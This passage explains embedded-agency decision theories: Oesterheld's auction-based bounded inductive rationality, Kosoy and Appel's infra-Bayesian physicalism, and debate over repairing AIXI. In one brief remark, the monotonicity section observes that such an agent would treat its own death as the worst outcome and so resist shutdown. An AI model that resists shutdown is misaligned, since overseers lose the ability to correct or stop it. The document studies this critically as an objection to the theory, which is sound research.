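An example shows how the two parts work together. Suppose each round offers a new, remote digit of π, which pays 0 or 1, and a sure payment *x<sub>t</sub>* that varies. The hypothesis "take the sure payment and expect *x<sub>t</sub>*" is always correct, so from some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least *x<sub>t</sub>*. If the agent can't predict the digits, taking the digit earns slightly more than 0.49 on average, so the hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.49" requires the estimate to reach 0.49 too. The same argument applies to 0.499 and so on. In the limit, the agent's estimates are therefore at least the larger of *x<sub>t</sub>* and 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average. To do so,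 it must take the digit when *x<sub>t</sub>* is below 1/2 and the payment when *x<sub>t</sub>* is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Comparing hypotheses by their average rewards alone would not be enough. Suppose the agent receives whatever number it picks, and that poor days offer 0.2 and 0.4 while rich days offer 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent tests "pick the largest" on poor days and "pick the smallest" on rich days, the worse rule averages 0.6 and the better one 0.4. Promises correct for this, because "pick the largest" can promise 0.9 on a rich day and achieve it.

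### An auction for control of each choice

Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that meets the criterion by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round. The allowances to any one hypothesis must add up to infinity over time, but the total handed out per round must shrink towards zero on average.

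For example, let 10 grams of dust count as a reward of 1. The open floor always yields 3 grams, and the space under the sofa always yields 1 gram. The sofa hypothesis recommends the sofa and promises 0.9, and the floor hypothesis recommends the floor and promises 0.3. Both start with 1.00 and receive an allowance of 0.12/*n* at the end of round *n*.

| Round | Sofa bid | Floor bid | Reward | Sofa account afterwards | Floor account afterwards |
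|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.25 |

In round 1 the sofa hypothesis pays 0.90, gets back 0.10 and receives an allowance of 0.12, which leaves 0.32, just enough to win once more. After that, it can outbid the floor only when its allowances have built up enough, which next happens in round 9, round 46 and about round 240. The tests never stop, but they become so rare that the average reward approaches 0.3. If 9 grams had gathered under the sofa by round 46, the hypothesis would leave that round with about 0.90 in its account and win the next one too.

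The general proof works the same way. A hypothesis that the agent rejects forever must have lost unlimited allowance in its tests, so its record falls without limit. The agent overestimates only when a winning hypothesis pays more than it gets back. Hypotheses can't lose more than they have received, so the average overestimate shrinks to zero.

The auction also takes little computation. The agent can introduce hypotheses gradually, and beyond running them, it does little more than find the largest bid. A logical inductor, by contrast, has to search for prices that balance all the traders' orders. If every hypothesis runs in quadratic time, the agent needs only slightly more than quadratic time.

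The agent does, however, need more computing time than its hypotheses. If it were only as fast as they are, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then reject the hypothesis without testing it. By the same argument, no computable agent can cover all computable hypotheses, provided it keeps facing real choices with estimates below 1. This matters for realism because the standard can always be raised by enlarging the class of hypotheses, and no computable agent meets the highest version.

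### Guaranteed rewards and random-looking ones

Two theorems describe the rewards of any agent that meets the criterion and whose class contains all efficient hypotheses. One applies when an efficient program can identify, in each round, an option and a minimum reward for taking it. The agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of those minimums. An agent that can always choose a guaranteed sum therefore can't keep losing it to a money pump.

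The other theorem covers options whose rewards look random, such as bets on the digits of π. Suppose an efficient program can calculate an option's average reward for each round, and nobody with the agent's computing power can pick out in advance a series of rounds in which the rewards differ on average from these values. Then in the long run the agent does at least as well as if it always took that option. It thus learns to value a gamble at its expected reward, which Bayesian decision theory requires from the start.

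The guarantee also holds in a problem much like Skalse's, with a sure payment of 0.5 and a box that holds 1 only if the agent's program takes the sure payment. An agent that always knew what the box held and always took the better option would contradict itself, because if it knew it would take the sure payment, it would know the box was full and take the box instead. An agent that meets the criterion takes the sure payment in almost every round, and the box is empty whenever the agent tries it.

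### Learning from rewards received

The auction has no counterpart to Garrabrant's rich trader. A hypothesis that predicts a low reward for taking the 10-dollar bill can't stop the agent from taking it, because a hypothesis gains control only by promising a higher reward than its competitors. When the agent follows the hypothesis "take the 10 and expect 10", it gets the promised reward, so it comes to take the 10 in nearly every round. The theory's main achievement is to give an exact standard of choice without defining what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

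Theories of regret minimisation, a common approach to learning, do rely on such a definition. They compare the agent's total reward with what some fixed strategy would have earned in the same rounds. In an interview on AXRP (2023), Oesterheld objected with an example. For every percentage point of probability that the agent will take the left of two boxes, somebody puts a million dollars in each box. They then add one dollar to the right box. An agent that always takes the left box gets 100 million dollars each time, but has a regret of one dollar because the right box held one dollar more. To minimise regret, it has to learn to take the right box, which then contains only 1 dollar.

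A causal decision theorist might defend going right, so leaving out counterfactuals does not make the theory neutral between causal and evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking only the opaque box guarantees a million dollars, so the agent learns to take one box. By contrast, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that reinforcement learners which estimate a value for each action can't settle on a policy unless its actions are optimal given that policy. Taking one box fails this condition, because when the predictor expects the agent to take one box, taking both would pay 1,000 dollars more.

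The result for Newcomb's problem also requires the predictor to foresee the agent's tests as well as its routine choices. If the agent tests actions at moments that the predictor can't foresee, the tests are as misleading as the would-be security guard's one-off theft, and Garrabrant showed that the agent then learns to take both boxes. An agent that learns from rewards alone can't tell whether an action causes good results or is only a sign of them, so it would presumably learn to pay the predictor who writes about termites.

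### Two such agents in a game

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when two of these agents play the same game in every round, each will average at least the reward it could guarantee itself with a single action, whatever the other did. They also proved that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their minimums, some pair of agents that meet the criterion will play arbitrarily close to it.

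This allows a wide range of outcomes. With the payoffs from the twin prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0), a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Two agents can therefore learn to cooperate nearly always, or to defect nearly always. One agent can also exploit the other in 60 per cent of rounds and cooperate with it in the rest, so that the exploiter averages 4.2 and the other averages 1.2. (Dividing the payoffs by 5 turns them into rewards between 0 and 1.)

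The freedom arises because the criterion requires tests but leaves their timing open, and in a game the timing can decide the result. In the proof, each agent keeps up cooperation by holding its estimate at, say, 2, although it usually receives 3. The hypothesis "defect and expect 5" predicts a higher payoff than the estimate, so the agent has to test it, but does so only in a few rounds set aside for testing, when the other agent defects too. Defecting earns 1 each time, which discredits the hypothesis. Even "cooperate and expect 2.9", which is right in nearly every round, fails because only the designated tests count and the other agent defects in those.

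The theorem shows only that suitable pairs of agents exist, so it doesn't predict what two independently designed agents will do. Oesterheld explained on AXRP that exact copies will cooperate because whenever one defects, so does the other, but if the agents differ, a hypothesis may end up defecting in rounds when the other agent cooperates. He was unsure whether cooperation would arise without careful tuning, and in his experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues write in their conclusion that the theory justifies playing a Nash equilibrium, but their theorem allows many other outcomes, and they list convergence to Nash equilibria as an open question.

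### Disasters, one-off choices and long plans

An agent could choose badly in its first million rounds and still meet the criterion, so the criterion can't guide a person facing a single important decision.

Testing is also dangerous. A logical inductor can test a new trader with a budget so small that it hardly moves the prices, but choices don't come in such small amounts. Oesterheld's example was advice to exercise more, which nobody can check by ignoring it. Suppose the robot could drive down the cellar stairs, and some hypothesis recommends this every day and promises a reward of 1. If the robot never tries the stairs and never expects a full reward of 1 elsewhere, it fails the criterion, but if it tries them, it may break. The guarantees don't rule this out because, like the one for Lattimore's BayesExp, they concern only what the agent can still achieve. A designer could leave the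 stairs off the list, but would have to know about the danger beforehand.

The agent is also short-sighted by design. If a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards of the next thousand rounds, the agent should still take it. Oesterheld thought hypotheses might instead bid for the total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, though he had not worked this out in detail. A hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan could then lose control to a bad one halfway through.

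*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, which credits Oesterheld with solving Garrabrant's problem for single decisions, describes a further difficulty. Suppose an action leads to a coin flip the next day and, a day later, to a reward of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder would pay up to that much for the right to its reward. If owners must sell whenever somebody offers more than they paid, a bidder called a "hyena" can wait for the flip, then offer 11 after heads and nothing after tails. The sensible bidder then receives 11 or 5, an average of 8, and will lose the auction to an action worth only 9. If owners may refuse to sell, a bidder that starts out rich can keep the rights to rewards over long periods and shut out better bidders. Competition among several hyenas would push the price after heads towards 15 and solve the problem, but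 only if enough bidders watch the coin.

Engineers worked on similar questions long before this theory. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, trace learning by internal markets back to John Holland's rule-based systems and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine". In Baum's machine, the highest bidder buys the right to act from the previous winner, so a bidder can profit by leaving the world in a state that others will pay for. A later version comes with a proof that an equilibrium of the market yields the best overall policy. This result about equilibrium does not give the long-run guarantees that Oesterheld and colleagues proved for single decisions.

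### The four questions for bounded inductive agents

An agent meets the criterion of bounded inductive rationality if and only if it does not overestimate in the long run and covers every hypothesis in a given class. The criterion doesn't rank the agents that meet it.

An ordinary computer can run such an agent in a world that contains predictors and other agents of the same kind. As with logical induction, the program has to run forever with growing resources, and no one can tell from a finite record of its choices whether it meets the condition.

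The theory leaves open the choice of hypothesis class, allowances and timing of tests. These choices may matter little when an option's rewards are guaranteed, but in the prisoner's dilemma they can determine whether an agent gets a payoff of 3 or 1. The decision rule is less open, because learning from rewards received already favours evidential reasoning.

Someone still has to list the options and supply the reward, and nothing in the world may alter the hypotheses' accounts. The theory also still treats thinking as separate from acting. In the room where a thermostat cuts the power, the robot's reward would reflect the heat of its computer, and a hypothesis could recommend doing less. But the auction has to run all the active hypotheses before it can compare their bids, so the computer is already hot by the time that recommendation wins.

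## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: a precise theory without a built-in boundary

Bounded inductive rationality depends on someone who lists the agent's options, and Orseau and Ring's definition depends on a designer outside the world. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel tried to do without either. Their hypotheses describe the world from nobody's point of view, and the agent has to find itself in that world by looking for places where its own program runs. The theory combines a decision rule for agents with incomplete hypotheses with a definition of what it means for the physical world to run a program.

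### Choosing by the worst case

In an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, every event has one probability. Appel and Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, wanted a theory for agents whose hypothesis class has no grain of truth, so they let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. Nothing in the hypothesis makes one distribution in the set more likely than another, a situation that economists call Knightian uncertainty. Given a set *K*, the agent picks the policy with the highest average reward in the worst case:

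$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in K}\ \mathrm{E}_{P}[\text{reward of }\pi]$$

For example, suppose a ticket pays 1 dollar if a certain bet wins, and the robot knows only that the chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.6. The robot values the ticket by its worst case, 0.30 dollars, so it would prefer a sure 0.35 dollars. A Bayesian robot that settled on a chance of 0.45 would pay 0.44 dollars for the ticket, and would lose 0.14 dollars on average if the true chance was 0.3.

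Let *p* be the chance that the bet wins. A ticket that pays if the bet loses is worth 0.40 dollars in the worst case. But the two tickets together are worth exactly 1 dollar, because the value of *p* that is worst for one ticket is best for the other. If the robot may take only one ticket, it should toss a coin to choose. It then gets the dollar with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, whatever *p* is. This is better than taking the ticket with the higher worst-case value, which is only 0.40 dollars.

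The rule helps an agent that is too small to model its whole world, because the agent can leave part of the world unspecified instead of guessing. In the AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes an agent that can understand the even-numbered bits of a sequence but not the odd-numbered ones. If the agent treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses and they are not, it may never learn the pattern in the even bits either.

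The vacuum robot could run into the same trouble. Suppose dust gathers in the left corner on 80 per cent of days. Crumbs in the right corner depend on the owner, who is too complicated for the robot to model and happens to drop some every day. The robot starts with two equally probable hypotheses:

| | Chance of dust on the left | Chance of crumbs on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
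| Hypothesis B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

After 20 days, with dust on the left on 16 of them, the odds are about 2,700 to 1 in favour of B. The robot now expects dust on the left only half the time, although A's figure was right from the start. If both hypotheses instead allow any pattern of crumbs, the crumbs can't favour either one, and the record of the left corner alone favours A by about 47 to 1.

Kosoy explained that the agent is therefore sure to get at least the worst-case value on average as long as the true world lies somewhere in the set, even if it matches none of the agent's distributions.

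Worst-case choice can conflict with ordinary updating, however, by making the robot change its plan. Suppose a bag holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and the robot wins a dollar if it is yellow. If it is not yellow, the robot learns this and wins a dollar by betting correctly on red or black. Before the draw, the robot prefers to plan on black, because it then wins with every black or yellow ball, a chance of exactly 2/3. With red, its chance could be as low as 1/3. If the ball is not yellow and the robot updates each distribution in the usual way, its preference reverses. The bag might contain no black balls, so a bet on black could have no chance of winning, while a bet on red has a chance of at least 1/3. The robot therefore switches to red, even though it preferred the plan to bet on black before the draw.

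Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this. Each distribution keeps an extra number for the value of the branches that the observation has ruled out (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). If *k* of the 90 balls are yellow, that number is *k*/90. Black is then worth (60 − *k*)/90 + *k*/90 = 2/3, as before, and red is worth 30/90 + *k*/90, which is 1/3 in the worst case. Kosoy acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already found an equivalent rule.

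### When the physical world runs a program

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output percepts. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, so a program that uses them also needs rules for turning particles into the pixels of a robot's camera. Kosoy and Appel call these bridge rules. They are long, and they make the camera seem far more important than it is. For example, a hypothesis about percepts might need only 20 more bits to add the exception that a constant of nature doubles whenever every pixel is black, as when a towel covers the camera. Its prior weight would then be about a millionth of the original's. In the language of physics, the same exception would need a very long description, because the camera is an arbitrary lump of matter.

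A physicalist hypothesis consists of a set Φ of possible histories of the whole physical world and a set Θ of joint distributions over these histories and the outputs of programs. It leaves out percepts. Let *y* be a list with one output for every program, and let Γ be the set of all such lists. Only one list is mathematically correct, but the agent hasn't run all the programs, so it doesn't know which. The histories and the program outputs can depend on each other. In a world with a working calculator, for instance, the number on the screen matches the output of the program the calculator runs.

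On Kosoy and Appel's account, the world runs a program if the physical state would have looked different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform makes this exact. It adds a variable α, the set of lists that the physical state leaves open. If every list in α contains the same output for a program, the world has run that program. For a distribution θ over *y*, α and the physical state *x*, the definition is

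$$\theta\in\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)\iff \theta(y,\alpha,x)=0\ \text{unless}\ y\in\alpha,\ \text{and}\ \ \theta_s\in\Theta\ \text{for every}\ s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

$$\text{where}\qquad \theta_s(y',x)=\sum_{\alpha\,\ni\, y'}\ \sum_{y\,:\,s(y)=y'}\theta(y,\alpha,x)$$

Here *s* is any rule that replaces lists with other lists. To get θ<sub>*s*</sub>, one replaces each *y* with *s*(*y*), deletes the cases where *s*(*y*) is not in α, and then ignores α. In other words, one may change the outputs in any way the physical state leaves open, and the result must still agree with the hypothesis. Deleting cases removes probability, so Θ also contains incomplete distributions, whose probabilities add up to less than 1.

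The smallest example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one physical bit. The world has run the program if α is {0} or {1}, and has not run it if α is {0, 1}.

Suppose the bit always equals the output, and the hypothesis leaves open which value they have. If both are 0 and α is {0, 1}, swapping the outputs gives an output of 1 with a bit of 0. The new output is still in α, so this result has to agree with the hypothesis, but it doesn't, because the bit and the output now differ. The bridge transform therefore excludes α = {0, 1}. If α is {0}, the new output is outside α, so the definition deletes the case and no contradiction arises, which means that the world certainly runs the program.

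Now suppose a fair coin decides the bit, regardless of the program's output. With α = {0, 1}, the bit is still a fair coin after the swap, so the world may not be running the program. But α = {0} also passes the test, because the swap again takes the output outside α. So the bridge transform leaves completely open whether the world runs the program.

In an intermediate case, the bit matches the output 75 per cent of the time, as if it copied the output half the time and came from a coin toss otherwise. Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest possible probability that the program is idle is 1 minus the total variation distance between the bit's distributions under the two outputs. This distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here the bit is 0 with probability 0.75 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.25 if the output is 1. The distance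 is therefore 0.5, and the program runs with probability at least 0.5.

The definition works only with sets of distributions. If the hypothesis made it certain that the output is 1, while a coin still decided the bit, changing the output to 0 would contradict the hypothesis. The program would then count as running even though the bit doesn't depend on its output. Kosoy wrote that with single distributions, more or less every program counts as always running.

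### How the agent finds itself

The agent knows its own program, *G*, which takes the history so far as input and outputs an action. Suppose the input is "sofa ahead" and the output is left or right. If the wheels would end up in different places depending on the output, then the room runs *G* on this input, so the hypothesis predicts that the robot will see a sofa ahead. If nothing physical depends on the output, the robot can ignore the hypothesis, since nothing it decides would matter there. The desktop computer in the corner needs no special treatment, since it is just the part of the room through which the output of *G* affects everything else.

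In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the number of copies of a program doesn't matter. Kosoy defended this by asking Filan to imagine two servers that run the same AI, then two servers side by side, then one computer that calculates every byte twice in case of errors. It is never clear where two copies become one, so she concluded that the number is not well defined.

To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps only the distributions in which the outputs of *G* match π, and takes the worst case among them:

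$$\mathrm{Loss}(\pi)=\max_{\substack{\theta\,\in\,\mathrm{Br}\\ G\text{ follows }\pi}}\ \mathrm{E}_{\theta}\,[L(y,\alpha)]$$

Here Br is the bridge transform averaged over the hypotheses in the prior, and *L* is the agent's loss, which the best policy minimizes.

This bears on the problem of the 5-dollar and 10-dollar bills. A physicalist hypothesis can leave the agent's own outputs completely open, so it includes distributions in which the agent takes the 10 and what happens next. Functional decision theory requires someone to supply a graph of what depends on the agent's decision, whereas an infra-Bayesian physicalist agent has many hypotheses about this and can learn from evidence which are right. But if it never takes the 10, it still depends on its prior for a sensible view of what would happen if it did.

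If *G* had to match π on every input, the agent would also be responsible for cases where somebody runs *G* on false memories, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore require a match only on histories whose earlier steps the world has also run, whose actions *G* chose, and on which the agent's computer has given correct results. They call this definition tentative.

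If there is a boundary between agent and environment, and the environment responds only to actions the agent takes, a selfish physicalist agent gets the same loss for each policy as a dualistic agent would. The losses no longer match if a predictor simulates the agent, because the selfish physicalist agent then counts the simulation among its own experiences.

The loss depends on which programs run and what they output, but not on the physical state. A selfish agent can care about the inputs on which the world runs *G*. A robot that wants a clean room has to care about whether the world runs a program that simulates a clean room. A real clean floor then has no more value than a simulation of one on the desktop computer. Kosoy told Filan that people may find this objectionable or liberating. The robot's owner would surely object, but a loss that depends directly on floors would need rules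 for translating every possible physics into floors, and Kosoy and Appel introduced their theory to avoid such rules.

### Preferences that the theory rules out

A more serious restriction follows from the coin-toss example, in which the bridge transform never excludes that the program runs. Suppose the program simulates an animal in pain. The robot can leave the physical bit to the coin or connect it so that it copies the program's output. The worst-case losses are:

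| | Leaves the bit to the coin | Connects the bit |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that loses 1 if the program runs | 1 | 1 |
| Robot that loses 1 if the program is idle | 1 | 0 |

The robot that wants to prevent the pain has no reason to leave the bit alone, because in the worst case the program runs anyway. Only the robot that wants the program to run has a reason to choose one option over the other. The general rule, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, is that for given outputs, running more programs can only lower an agent's loss or leave it unchanged.

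The bridge transform has this property because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations. Kosoy's example was that something smaller than quantum fields might be running programs unknown to physicists. If the agent had ruled those programs out, a better theory of physics would contradict its beliefs instead of refining them.

But people's preferences don't follow the monotonicity principle. Under this principle, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery can never make things worse. A selfish agent that follows it has to regard its own death as the worst possible outcome, which would make the agent harder to shut down.

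Kosoy and Appel offered several responses. They thought it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists and need a different theory. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that people should accept the principle even though it is odd. Another possibility they raised was that a person who prefers death to suffering may be giving weight to an afterlife, since an agent that has never died can't be certain that nothing follows. They added that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's preferences would probably do little harm, because it would go wrong mainly when the alternatives were total destruction and something worse.

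That doesn't help a realist, though it may reassure an engineer. AIXI can pursue any computable reward, but this theory excludes a goal as ordinary as preventing an animal's pain. A year after publishing the formalism, Kosoy called its conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it.

### A version without the monotonicity principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a repair, for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics. The new "conservative" bridge transform keeps only the distributions from the old one in which α is as large as possible, then adds whatever is needed to satisfy the consistency conditions. Under the new transform, the program is certainly idle when the coin decides the bit. The robot that wants to prevent the pain leaves the bit alone, because it expects a loss of 0 if it does so and 1 if it connects the bit.

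The conservative transform loses a property of the original transform called refinement. Under refinement, narrowing a hypothesis can only narrow the conclusions about which programs run. Suppose the physical world has only one possible state. If the hypothesis leaves a program's output open, the conservative transform implies that the program certainly does not run. If the hypothesis makes the output certain to be 0, the transform implies that the program certainly runs. Ruling out the other outputs therefore reverses the agent's conclusion, although nothing physical has changed.

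Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 but rejected it because they expected the loss of refinement to damage the agent's ability to learn. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats the monotonicity problem as solved but contains no theorem about learning, so nobody has shown that their worry was mistaken.

### Pessimism, priors and computing time

Choosing by the worst case can be far too cautious. If the true chance of winning the bet is 0.6, the robot that takes a sure 0.35 gives up an average of 0.25 each time. If the hypothesis allows anything, every policy may have the same worst case, and then the rule provides no basis for choosing between them. Filan asked what the agent would lose by averaging over the set instead. Kosoy replied that it would become a Bayesian agent again, with guarantees only for worlds that fit its prior.

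The agent doesn't have to be pessimistic about everything, because it can assign probabilities to whole sets. Suppose it thinks the ranges "0.3 to 0.6" and "0.5 to 0.6" are equally likely. It then values the ticket at ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.40, whereas the worst case over both ranges is 0.30. This makes the rule much more reasonable, but someone has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities. The evidence alone can't determine that choice, and the choice can change which action is best.

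The theory also needs a prior over hypotheses, and Kosoy wants one that favours simplicity. She described how to build it as Solomonoff did, but with programs that consult an unspecified oracle as a source of Knightian uncertainty. But the 2021 theory doesn't fix such a prior, and one built this way would presumably depend on a choice of universal machine, as AIXI's does. Physicalism does improve what the prior measures, since the towel over the camera no longer looks like a simple cause of new physics.

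Physicalism may also make the agent harder to manipulate. Beings in another universe could simulate the robot's computer and store its percepts somewhere easy to describe. If this shortens the bridge rules by 100 bits, a dualistic robot will consider the simulation 2<sup>100</sup> times as probable as it otherwise would, and the beings can influence its choices through false predictions. Kosoy and Appel think that such attacks remain possible against physicalist agents, but that the false hypothesis would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

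The theory has no practical version for computers with limited resources. Ten programs that each answer yes or no have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible lists of outputs, and therefore 2<sup>1024</sup>, or about 10<sup>308</sup>, possible sets α. An algorithm might avoid going through them all, but Kosoy and Appel left the computational complexity of the bridge transform as an open question. Kosoy told Filan that the amount of computation needed by infra-Bayesian agents in general depends on the prior, as it does for ordinary agents. A simplicity prior without limits on computation leads to an uncomputable agent, but a prior over a small class of simple environments may be manageable.

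The first working agents are much simpler than the theory. Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent for problems where the situation resets after every choice. They made it practical by storing only the corner points of each set, since the worst case always occurs at one of them. The agent had lower worst-case regret than the standard learning agents they compared it with, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. But it has no bridge transform and doesn't look for its own program in a physical world.

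### Proofs about learning

Most of the progress since 2021 concerns regret, which here means how far an agent falls short of the best reward it could have guaranteed itself. Suppose one slot machine wins between 30 and 60 per cent of the time, and another between 40 and 50 per cent. The best win rate the agent can guarantee is 40 per cent, by always playing the second machine. If it does so and wins 40 per cent of the time, it has no regret, even if the first machine would have won 60 per cent of the time. Small regret is therefore a weaker result than in ordinary learning theory, but an agent can achieve it even when the odds keep shifting within these ranges.

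In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied an agent that has to learn such ranges from experience. For certain natural classes of hypotheses, she found an algorithm and proved an upper limit on its regret. For some special cases, she also proved lower limits that no algorithm can beat. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) analyses a broader class of problems, in which each action has a set of possible distributions over what the agent observes. It uses a measure of how much reward an agent could be missing if the true hypothesis is one that its observations hardly distinguish from its current model.

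These results support the decision rule, but they don't cover physicalist agents. Kosoy told Filan that the 2021 work proved no bounds on loss, though she expected some simple ones. For instance, if a free and harmless experiment reveals which world the agent is in, the agent's loss should be the same as if it had known from the start. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still said the biggest gap was the missing connection to learning theory, and listed even the definition of regret for physicalist agents as future work.

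Kosoy reported after a year that she had found no new problems with the framework. This is weaker evidence than it would be for an easier theory. adamShimi, who summarized the introductory posts, called them "really dense", and several readers of the 2021 work said the mathematics had put them off.

### The four questions for infra-Bayesian physicalism

The exact condition is to have the lowest worst-case loss, after applying the bridge transform to every hypothesis in the prior. Kosoy and Appel also define a score for programs. They draw policies at random from a fixed distribution ξ and ask how often one does at least as well as the agent's own policy:

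$$g(G)=-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\bigl[\mathrm{Loss}(\pi)\le \mathrm{Loss}(\text{policy of }G)\bigr]$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the agent's score is 10. Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to define a physicalist AIXI, because no agent can have an infinite score. They expect that programs can achieve arbitrarily high scores by searching by brute force for a near-optimal policy, but they haven't proved it. So intelligence may have an exact scale with no maximum, which is less than realism in Ngo's sense requires.

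An agent inside the world can score highly, because the theory evaluates ordinary programs and its hypotheses need not describe everything in the world. Nobody has shown that such an agent would learn well, or that a computer of realistic size could run one.

Someone using the theory still has to choose the prior, the loss, the version of the bridge transform, and which uncertainties get probabilities. The theory does specify the decision rule, which behaves much like functional decision theory.

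Infra-Bayesian physicalism separates the agent from the world less sharply than AIXI does. The agent has no fixed place in the world, and the world may destroy it or contain several copies of it. But someone still has to specify the program *G*, its possible inputs and its possible actions. The formal guarantees that researchers hope for also require that the agent's memory be uncorrupted. And the agent chooses only among policies, so the thermostat that reacts to the computer's heat remains a problem.

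Kosoy suspects that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become physicalists of roughly this kind, which would vindicate much of realism. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that there is a deeper truth behind the theory, since solving one problem, the privileged position of the observer, turned out to address several others. This is some evidence, but the theory addresses some of those problems only by stipulation. For example, it lets an agent care about things it doesn't observe, as long as they are computations. Infra-Bayesian physicalism shows that an exact theory for agents without a built-in boundary can exist, at least for finite sets of programs and physical states, but it doesn't yet show that an agent with limited resources could meet the standard such a theory sets.

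## Whether AIXI's dualism can be repaired or discredits the approach

Newton's formula for momentum gives a value about 0.5 per cent too low at a tenth of the speed of light, and physicists corrected the formula without giving up the idea of momentum. Someone who thinks perfect rationality is well defined for embedded agents can see AIXI the same way, as a formula that is right for an agent separate from its environment and needs a correction for an agent that is part of it.

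If perfect rationality makes sense only for dualistic agents, no repair to AIXI will produce an ideal theory for agents that are part of their world. A sceptic might compare the search for such a theory to a search for the centre of the Earth's surface. The surface would have a centre if the Earth were a flat disc, but no point on the surface of a sphere is more central than any other, so a more accurate map would not help.

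The comparison with Newton has some mathematical support. Suppose an agent's hypotheses are pairs, each with a policy π that produces the agent's actions and an environment ν that produces its percepts. If the agent's prior treats the two as independent, the weight of a pair is *w<sub>π</sub>w<sub>ν</sub>*. Write π(*h*,*a*) for the probability that the policy gives to the actions in the history *h* and to the next action *a*, and ν(*h*) for the probability that the environment gives to the percepts in *h*. The agent's prediction for the next percept *e* is then

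$$\frac{\sum_{\pi,\nu} w_\pi w_\nu\,\pi(h,a)\,\nu(h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\sum_{\pi,\nu} w_\pi w_\nu\,\pi(h,a)\,\nu(h)}=\frac{\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(h)}$$

Wyeth and Hutter show that the policy terms cancel and the right-hand side is the kind of prediction AIXI makes. With a prior of this kind, the robot's choice of the short route is no evidence of a clogged fan. AIXI is thus the special case in which an agent's characteristics carry no information about its surroundings. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes a similar point about decision theory, that causal reasoning is correct for an agent separate from the system it models but artificial for an agent inside it.

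However, a theory can agree with AIXI in the special case without being a modification of AIXI. Infra-Bayesian physicalism also matches a dualistic agent when a real boundary separates the agent from its environment. Similarly, relativity gives nearly the same predictions as Newton's theory at low speeds, but it replaced his account of space and time. So a realist who believes an exact ideal exists still has to decide whether researchers will reach it by modifying AIXI.

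### Four combinations of answers

People have defended all four combinations, although some of them fit their place in the table only roughly.

| | Build on AIXI | Start elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| An exact ideal probably exists | *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | Kosoy |
| An exact ideal may not exist | Wyeth | Ngo in 2020 |

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents its agents as a step towards defining the ultimate embedded agent, and as a possible gold standard for agents that learn among other agents. Kosoy also wants an exact theory but built a new formalism, which Wyeth and Hutter call a "more extreme" departure from AIXI's framework. Her scale of intelligence is exact but seems to have no maximum, so she belongs in the top row only if such a scale counts as an ideal.

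Wyeth, whose doctoral research Hutter advises, thinks that theories of embedded agency should build on AIXI, but he is not sure that the requirements for such a theory are clear enough to determine a unique one. He distinguishes between the best decision, the best policy and the best design for a whole agent. When a scanner reads the robot's program, the design matters as well as the policy. He thinks that people who look for an ideal decision theory are trying to solve design problems with methods for comparing policies, and that this mismatch suggests there may be no best solution.

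His reasons for keeping AIXI are mostly about how to do research. His essay series *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes to state AIXI's supposed failures rigorously within its own theory, and he expects that many of them can be repaired within that theory or never arise in practice. He points out that complexity theorists routinely prove theorems about the obstacles they meet. An exact account of where AIXI breaks down would be worth having even if no perfect theory replaced AIXI, so someone can work on AIXI without being a realist about rationality.

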